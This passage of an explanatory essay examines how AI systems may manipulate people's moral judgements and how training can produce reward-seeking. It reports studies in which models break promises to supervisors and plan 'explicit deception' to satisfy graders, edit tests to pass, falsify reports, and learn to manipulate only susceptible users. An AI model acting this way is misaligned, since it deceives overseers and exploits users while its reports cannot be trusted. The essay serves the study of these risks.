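Armstrong concludes that explaining seems to differ from manipulating only in whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better. He says that understanding is hard to measure, and that an AI rewarded for producing it has a reason to aim at particular mental states. Another commenter objects that this would make every good teacher a manipulator, and that teachers measure understanding well enough. The objection is stronger for arithmetic than for Ruth's case, because people who disagree about meat may also disagree about which facts she most needs to understand.

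### Intent, covertness and harm

Other researchers try to define manipulation by how it works. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), manipulation is persuasion that undermines a person's reasoning, while rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives their scrutiny. Ruth checked what the AI told her, so the AI persuaded her rationally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar distinction but adds that researchers disagree about how to draw it in practice.

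*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four ideas in existing definitions of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. If Ruth's AI gets more reward for cheap menus, and beans cost less than beef, it has an incentive to change her mind even if everything it tells her is true. But an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, since a system may fail to act on it, and an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance.

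Requiring intent narrows what counts as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss a definition on which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefits from it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) likewise says that an agent intends an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve its goal. By these definitions, the cheap-menu AI intends to change Ruth's verdict, but an AI that describes the farms only because the law requires it does not. Researchers have no agreed way to detect such intentions in a real system. Intending to change someone's mind can also be innocent, as when a friend shows Ruth the facts because she would want to know them.

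Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change her. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that a person who is aware of an influence is being persuaded if she assents to it and coerced if she doesn't. Ruth knew what the AI was telling her and chose to hear it out, so this counts as persuasion. If she didn't know that it preferred beans for their price, whether she was persuaded depends on how much she had to know, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues doubt that any general rule can settle that. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that people also manipulate each other openly. For example, a guilt trip can work on someone who sees what is happening.

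Harm is the least useful of the four for an AI that doesn't yet know what is right. By one definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Whether Ruth is better off for giving up meat depends partly on whether eating it was wrong, which is what the AI wanted to learn from her. Some researchers avoid this judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but then a program that teaches mathematics would count as manipulating its pupils.

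Koons's argument poses a problem for one test of value change. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations between people and AI, uses the category "value judgment distortion" for an AI that changes someone's sense of right and wrong in ways that do not reflect that person's authentic values. Its examples include confident moral verdicts that the user adopts without thinking critically. Ruth thought for a week, so she passes that part of the test. But if she has no innocent dispositions, someone has to decide which of her values are authentic. One answer is to use the values she held on a set date, though this is somewhat arbitrary.

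### Taking away the reason to influence people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid having to define manipulation. They call part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily say what they want for it and deliberate interference could easily damage it. People's political beliefs are an example. The AI may affect the delicate part but should not use that part as a means to its goal.

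To achieve this, designers choose a default action *ā* and score every other action as if the delicate part *Z* were unaffected by the choice:

score of *a* = expected reward if the AI does *a* while *Z* develops as it would have under *ā*

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way on the short path. An ordinary agent barges the person into the river. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate scores the short path as if the person were still there, so barging gains nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path.

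Suppose the designers treat Ruth's verdict on meat as delicate. The AI can tell her about farms while pursuing some other aim, and if she changes her mind, it will start planning meals without meat, but it gets no credit for the change. Much like the definitions based on intent, this approach classifies the explanation by what the AI stands to gain from it, regardless of whether the explanation was fair.

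The protection also removes the AI's reason to inform Ruth before asking for her verdict, which the other definitions preserve. If the AI scores its options as if explaining had no effect on her verdict, it can't take into account that her informed answer would be better evidence than her ignorant one. Designers could protect only her values and leave her beliefs open to change. But Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that it is hard to separate a person's beliefs cleanly from her preferences, and that the AI may not draw the line where people do.

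Removing the incentive also doesn't prevent accidents. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender system whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Treating preferences as delicate slowed this change with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that side effects the system has no incentive to cause are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, because they already withstand pressure from many sides. That assumption might not hold under ten years of broadcasts from one powerful source.

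### Whose preferences should judge the change

Carroll and colleagues, who gave the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, ask whose preferences an AI should serve when it can change them. Their model has a world state *s* and a "cognitive state" θ, which covers anything about the person that affects her evaluations, including her beliefs, emotions and values. Each action *a* can change both. Every θ has its own reward function, *R*(θ), which scores each change from one world state to the next. If no policy is best under all the reward functions the person could come to have, designers have to choose which reward function counts.

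They compare eight ways of choosing. The table applies them to Ruth, assuming she would at first have preferred the AI to leave the subject alone but is glad afterwards that it didn't.

| Notion of alignment | Whose evaluation counts | Does the AI explain? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ruth's at each moment | Yes, if her later satisfaction outweighs her early discomfort |
| Final reward | Ruth's at the end, looking back | Yes, if she ends up more satisfied than she otherwise would |
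| Initial reward | Ruth's before the conversation | No |
| Natural shifts reward | Ruth's as she would have developed without the AI | No, unless she would have changed her mind anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Ruth's at each moment, but the AI must leave her development unchanged | No |
| Myopic reward | Ruth's now, looking one step ahead | No |
| Privileged reward | That of one chosen Ruth, real or ideal | Depends on the choice |
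| Unambiguous desirability | Every Ruth the AI could produce | No, since the uninformed Ruth objects |

Carroll and colleagues find that each notion either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The last notion, which they propose themselves, allows influence only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. This rule protects Bob from the conspiracy theories but also leaves Ruth uninformed.

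A fixed standard is closest to privileged reward. With θ* for the chosen cognitive state, the AI maximises:

sum over *t* of *R*(*S*(*t*), *A*(*t*), *S*(*t* + 1); θ*)

Here *A*(*t*) is the action at time *t*, and θ* would stand for people with the dispositions *D*(0) under the conditions *C*(0). Initial reward is also tied to a date, but it preserves Ruth's ignorance along with her values. The fixed standard doesn't preserve that ignorance if *C*(0) requires knowledge of the facts. Carroll and colleagues object that choosing θ* is a moral judgement and that real people may never reach such an ideal state. The AI would have to estimate the verdicts of people in that state from people who fall short of it.

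An AI with a good choice of θ* may still change people and leave them dissatisfied, as the system that turned Derek into an unhappy poet did. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and therefore drinks two. This is a complete success by his original preferences, worth 0 compared with −1 for his old habit, but it is worth −5 by his new ones.

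If an AI knew that people with *D*(0) would want less animal suffering, it might frighten Ruth out of eating meat in the same way. As with harsh interrogation, this would be wrong by the fixed standard if people with *D*(0) would disapprove of it, even if it benefited animals. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model in a similar way, so that reward functions could score changes from one set of preferences to another.

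Carroll and colleagues' example of Diana shows why such judgements need more than a formula. When Diana is tired, she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but after exercising she is glad it did. Her case has the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would approve of turning the tired Diana into the energetic one and disapprove of turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, yet a rule based only on the numbers must treat them alike. The conditions *C*(0) could distinguish the cases by excluding judgements made while exhausted or based on falsehoods.

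Ruth's case may not involve a change of values. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to say that someone's reward function had changed when only her beliefs had, and they suggest scoring outcomes by how she would evaluate them with correct beliefs. On that approach, even initial reward could favour telling Ruth about the farms. But they point out that existing methods for learning what people want mix preferences with beliefs, moods and biases, so an AI using those methods might record Ruth's new beliefs as a change in what she wants.

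### Permitted ways of changing a mind

Yudkowsky's objection to lists applies to lists of forbidden methods. The commenter who defended teachers suggests that designers instead list what the AI may do and forbid the rest, as in computer security, where rejecting everything by default is usually safer than accepting it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a proposal for teaching AI systems values from the start of training, uses such a list, allowing AI to influence people only through evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument. The selective lesson about pigs would arguably still be allowed, since it consists of evidence. Armstrong thinks one can define explanation but doubts one can define manipulation-free explanation.

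An AI with a fixed standard need not treat the list as final, because which methods are permissible also depends on what people with *D*(0) would approve of. This seems circular, since the AI must know which methods are acceptable before it can safely ask people anything. Another commenter on Armstrong's post proposes starting with a rough model of what people approve of and using it to restrict the AI's questions and explanations. Armstrong agrees that this might work without a complete account of human values. The AI would have plenty to start from, because people condemned lies, flattery and threats long before any date at which the standard might be fixed.

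People's opinions about manipulation are less reliable after an AI has influenced them. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) describes an AI that changes its users' views of what counts as manipulation, so that they regard covert influence as legitimate persuasion. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand how they want a system to influence them, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. Ruth's approval afterwards is weak evidence if the AI has also changed her idea of a fair argument. Her answer beforehand would be harder to corrupt, but she would have told the AI to leave the subject alone.

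## What experiments show about AI systems that learn from people's approval

As long as people say what is true, a direct learner behaves like a say-so agent, which counts whatever people say is right as right. Someone who trains an AI by rewarding approved behaviour therefore can't tell from its good behaviour which one they have built. Recent experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots, try to distinguish the two by creating situations where approval doesn't match what it is meant to indicate.

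### What the grader wants and what people want

After learning to imitate text, most language models go through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader can be a person, but for tasks like programming it is often a program that tests the result. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker resembles a say-so agent, with the grader's score in place of what people say.

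Researchers from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research change a model's beliefs about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. One model they tried sided with users because it thought graders would reward that. To change a model's beliefs, they train it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that present the grader's tastes as fact. If they simply told the model what the grader likes, a capable model might recognise this as a test.

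The first experiments changed only one belief at a time, and the results were ambiguous. A model that adopts a coding style after learning that the grader likes it may be trying to get a higher score. Or it may be trying to please users and, as a direct learner would, treating the grader's taste as evidence of theirs. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European Union law required a certain style. It inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

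The final method therefore puts two authorities in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants a style *f* and users want the opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. If *R* is the share of a copy's programs that use *f*, the measure is:

gap = *R*(grader wants *f*, users don't) − *R*(users want *f*, grader doesn't)

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows users has a gap of −100. A model that ignores both has a gap of zero. The styles are matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither the grader nor the users have better reasons for their preference.

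To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right authority, but the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training and note that the original model already favoured the grader. The method is therefore more reliable for showing that a model has changed than for showing which authority it ultimately tries to please.

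### A promise to a supervisor

The main experiment tests for such a change in OpenAI's o3, using four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) from a run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two of those three, so the models had not simply become more responsive to whatever was in the documents.

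Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. In this task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't complete its assignment without that tool. The table shows how often two of the checkpoints broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
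|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief roughly doubles the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplies them by almost 70 at the late one. When the model thinks honesty will be rewarded, the late checkpoint keeps its promise more often than the early one, so training did not simply make the model less honest. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model is under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

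The late checkpoint sometimes understood what people wanted. In one example that the researchers selected, it recalled that the leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure, even if the task gets done. It worked out that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests, described its plan as "explicit deception", and carried it out. An AI like this might know that people with the dispositions *D*(0) would disapprove of flooding the valley, and flood it anyway if its score depended on a "yes" from the present inhabitants. A better likelihood model would not help, because the AI already has the right belief but doesn't act on it.

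The experiment bears on whether rewarding a system for approved behaviour produces a direct learner. It doesn't contradict the argument that a direct learner has no reason to bias the evidence, because nobody gave these checkpoints a fixed standard of rightness as their goal. The checkpoints also did what they believed the grader favoured, without trying to change what it favoured. The grader in the documents was a program, so applying the result to human judges requires assuming that a model would treat them the same way.

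Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. On a set of short tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents about the grader never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

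The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from a single run. In the first attempt to find the effect elsewhere, a course project titled *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. That could mean that Olmo isn't a reward-seeker, but Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model might reflect a poor set-up. I would give both results some weight and treat the rise in o3 as real but possibly not general.

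### Why training might favour the grader

A trait can spread during training even if no grader rewards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next. In its simplest form, with reward in place of the number of offspring, it is:

change in the trait's average = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

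The covariance is positive if replies with the trait tend to get more approval than replies without it. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies flatter the user, and people approve of 80% of the flattering replies and 60% of the others, for an average of 70%. The covariance is 0.05, and dividing it by the average approval of 0.7 gives about 0.07. If training scales each kind of reply's share in proportion to its approval rate, the share that flatters rises from 50% to 57%, then to 64% in the next round.

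The equation applies in the same way whatever the reason the flattering replies did better. Users may have enjoyed the flattery, or the chatbot may have flattered them mostly when it also had something useful to say. In the second case, flattery spreads without anyone having wanted it, which Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking. Their version of the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models during training. An AI could become more manipulative in the same way if its manipulative replies happened to be ones people liked for other reasons.

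Reward-seeking may have a more specific advantage. A blog post, *Physics of RL*, sets out a toy model of it, in which a system's expected reward on a task is:

*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *l*

Here *p* is the chance that the system reasons about its reward, *s* is its average reward when it does, and *l* is its average reward when it relies on task-specific skills instead. If *s* is greater than *l*, training raises *p*. But if *p* starts at 1%, then 99% of the practice goes into the task-specific skills. Those skills may come to earn as much reward before reasoning about reward becomes common, and training then stops raising *p*.

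Training on varied tasks may favor reasoning about the grader over task-specific skills. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts, about 100 of which rely on reasoning about the grader and the rest on task-specific skills. If all the attempts are at one task, the skill for that task gets 9,900 of them. If they are spread over 100 unrelated tasks, each skill gets only 99. Reasoning about the grader still gets about 100 in total, and what the system learns from them may carry over from task to task. *Physics of RL* therefore hypothesizes that "more diverse RL increases the likelihood that reward-seeking emerges". In its simulations, the rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it prevails over task-specific skills.

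The result depends on assuming that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do. The post warns against taking the details too seriously. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, which they tested on several training set-ups. Their more developed theory similarly predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

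One reader of the blog post objected that usefulness across environments can't be what defines reward-seeking, since arithmetic is useful across environments too. The same could be said of trying to do what people really want, since a system could carry that aim from task to task. The grader's mistakes, rather than the variety of tasks, put such a system at a disadvantage. Suppose the grader rewards what people want in 990 tasks out of 1,000 and something else in the other ten. A system that always does what people want succeeds 990 times, and one that always does what the grader rewards succeeds 1,000 times. Adding more tasks where the grader rewards what people want doesn't change the gap, because both systems do equally well on them.

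### Approval without correctness

Two studies from 2024 had already shown that AI systems can earn approval without deserving it. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on simulated user feedback, such as a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded such behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else.

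Even such a small group can affect training. Suppose 60% of users, susceptible or not, approve of an honest reply, while 95% of susceptible users and 20% of the rest approve of a manipulative one. Manipulating everyone would lower overall approval to 21.5%, but manipulating only the susceptible 2% would raise it to 60.7%. The gain is tiny, but a model that can tell users apart loses no approval from the others, so training doesn't discourage the habit. Anyone who looked only at the overall approval rate would hardly notice a difference.

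Of these experiments, this one comes closest to an AI that manipulates the evidence about what is right, because the models influenced users to get a favourable verdict. However, the verdict was itself the goal, and the models were not using it to answer any further question. The users were also simulated. Williams and Carroll considered two remedies, further safety training and using another language model to filter out bad replies, but they caution that these may only seem promising.

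The second study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on people's judgements. The models became better at convincing human evaluators without becoming more correct. The researchers suspected that the training reward was at fault because it measured correctness imperfectly and left room to exploit evaluators' weaknesses. They therefore trained models again with a perfect reward, given only when an answer was correct or a program passed every test.

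Correctness then rose, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, nothing had rewarded the model for explaining itself well, so its explanations were often unconvincing and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. An AI that correctly judges the flooding to be wrong could have the same trouble persuading the inhabitants, who might well prefer a more fluent AI with worse judgement. Approval can therefore favour the wrong system even if neither is trying to manipulate anyone.

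The perfect reward is the closest these studies come to a fixed standard, since nothing the model said could change which answers were correct. But the researchers had an answer key and could use it to reward the model directly. Nobody has such a key for what people with *D*(0) would approve of, and an AI that has to learn this from people again depends on evaluators' judgments.

Since 2024, companies have put much more computing power into training with automatic graders, which don't respond to flattery. The o3 results suggest that this changes the form of the problem without removing it. Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of it in newer models. Early training snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity found traces of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled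 training episodes, even where the task didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. This is better evidence than the model's own words because it shows that the representation affected what the model did.

### How easily moral judgements move

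An AI rewarded for approval can get more of it by improving its conduct or by changing the people who judge it. How much it could gain by changing them depends on how firmly they hold their moral judgements.

Teng and colleagues made the most detailed measurement, in their experiment where a chatbot argued people towards leniency or strictness. Each person discussed four scenarios with the chatbot. The researchers express the shifts as Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by how much the measurements vary, and by convention 0.8 is large. The shifts ranged from about 0.7 to 1.6 straight after the conversations and from about 1.0 to 2.1 two weeks later. They were more modest in points on the rating scale, since a small shift can have a large *d* if most people make it.

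People at first rated the acts in the lenient condition 4.3 points worse, on average, than those in the strict condition. Two weeks after the chatbot had argued for more moderate ratings in both conditions, the difference was 2.1 points. Some of this narrowing may be the ordinary drift of extreme ratings towards the middle. But an AI that saw only the later ratings and took them at face value would conclude that people regard these acts as much more alike than they had said before talking to the chatbot.

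People changed their minds about how immoral an act was, but not about how severely to punish it. This difference could be useful to an AI that is trying to recover *D*(0). If two questions measure the same disposition and only one answer has changed, that is a sign that something other than the disposition has changed. This test isn't reliable, since the question about punishment may just be less sensitive, and a persuader who expected both questions could influence both answers.

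An AI's advice may influence people's moral judgments even without a supporting argument. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) used the dilemma of whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants read advice against the sacrifice, either with an argument or as a bare recommendation, and then said what they thought was the right thing to do. Both kinds of advice influenced their answers.

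This affects what an AI can learn from their answers. When Ruth changed her mind about eating meat, the facts about farms may have shown her something she was already disposed to condemn. A bare recommendation contains no facts about the case, so the answer of someone who follows it is little evidence of what they would approve of on reflection. It may instead reflect how far they trust the adviser, or how glad they are to have someone else settle a hard question. If the adviser is the same AI that later asks for their view, the answer it gets is its own opinion repeated.

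To measure such influence, researchers need to know what people would have said without it. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) describes a way to do this using eighteen moral dilemmas. Participants faced influence from other people, from an AI, or from an AI that gave its reasoning, and the researchers chose answers that mostly went against what participants would normally think. A separate control group answered the same dilemmas with no influence. Like the valleys that the AI stays out of, this group provides a baseline for comparison. Such a group is easy to recruit for a short experiment, but will be much harder to find once nearly everyone takes advice from chatbots.

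### Moral advice in everyday use

While experiments show what a chatbot can do when researchers tell it to persuade, Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* counts the ordinary conversations in which an AI might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Programming made up about 40% of use and carried very little of this risk. The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% had the potential for such distortion. Conversations in which distortion seemed to have actually happened were rarer, but followed a similar pattern.

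The 8% covers more than moral judgements, so it isn't the share of people whose sense of right and wrong an AI has changed. The study also had no control group, and a conversation record can't show what someone would have concluded alone. But the findings are still worrying for an AI that learns about rightness from people. Questions about what someone owes a partner or a parent are among the most common moral questions, and they come up in the conversations where the study found the most potential for distortion.

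In these conversations, the AI may only be trying to comfort someone or answer a question, but it can still change what that person says the next time anybody asks. A system with no motive to distort the evidence can therefore inherit evidence that earlier systems have changed. If its designers set the date for *D*(0) before chatbots were common, the system would have to correct for the chatbots' influence, whereas a later date would make that influence part of the standard.
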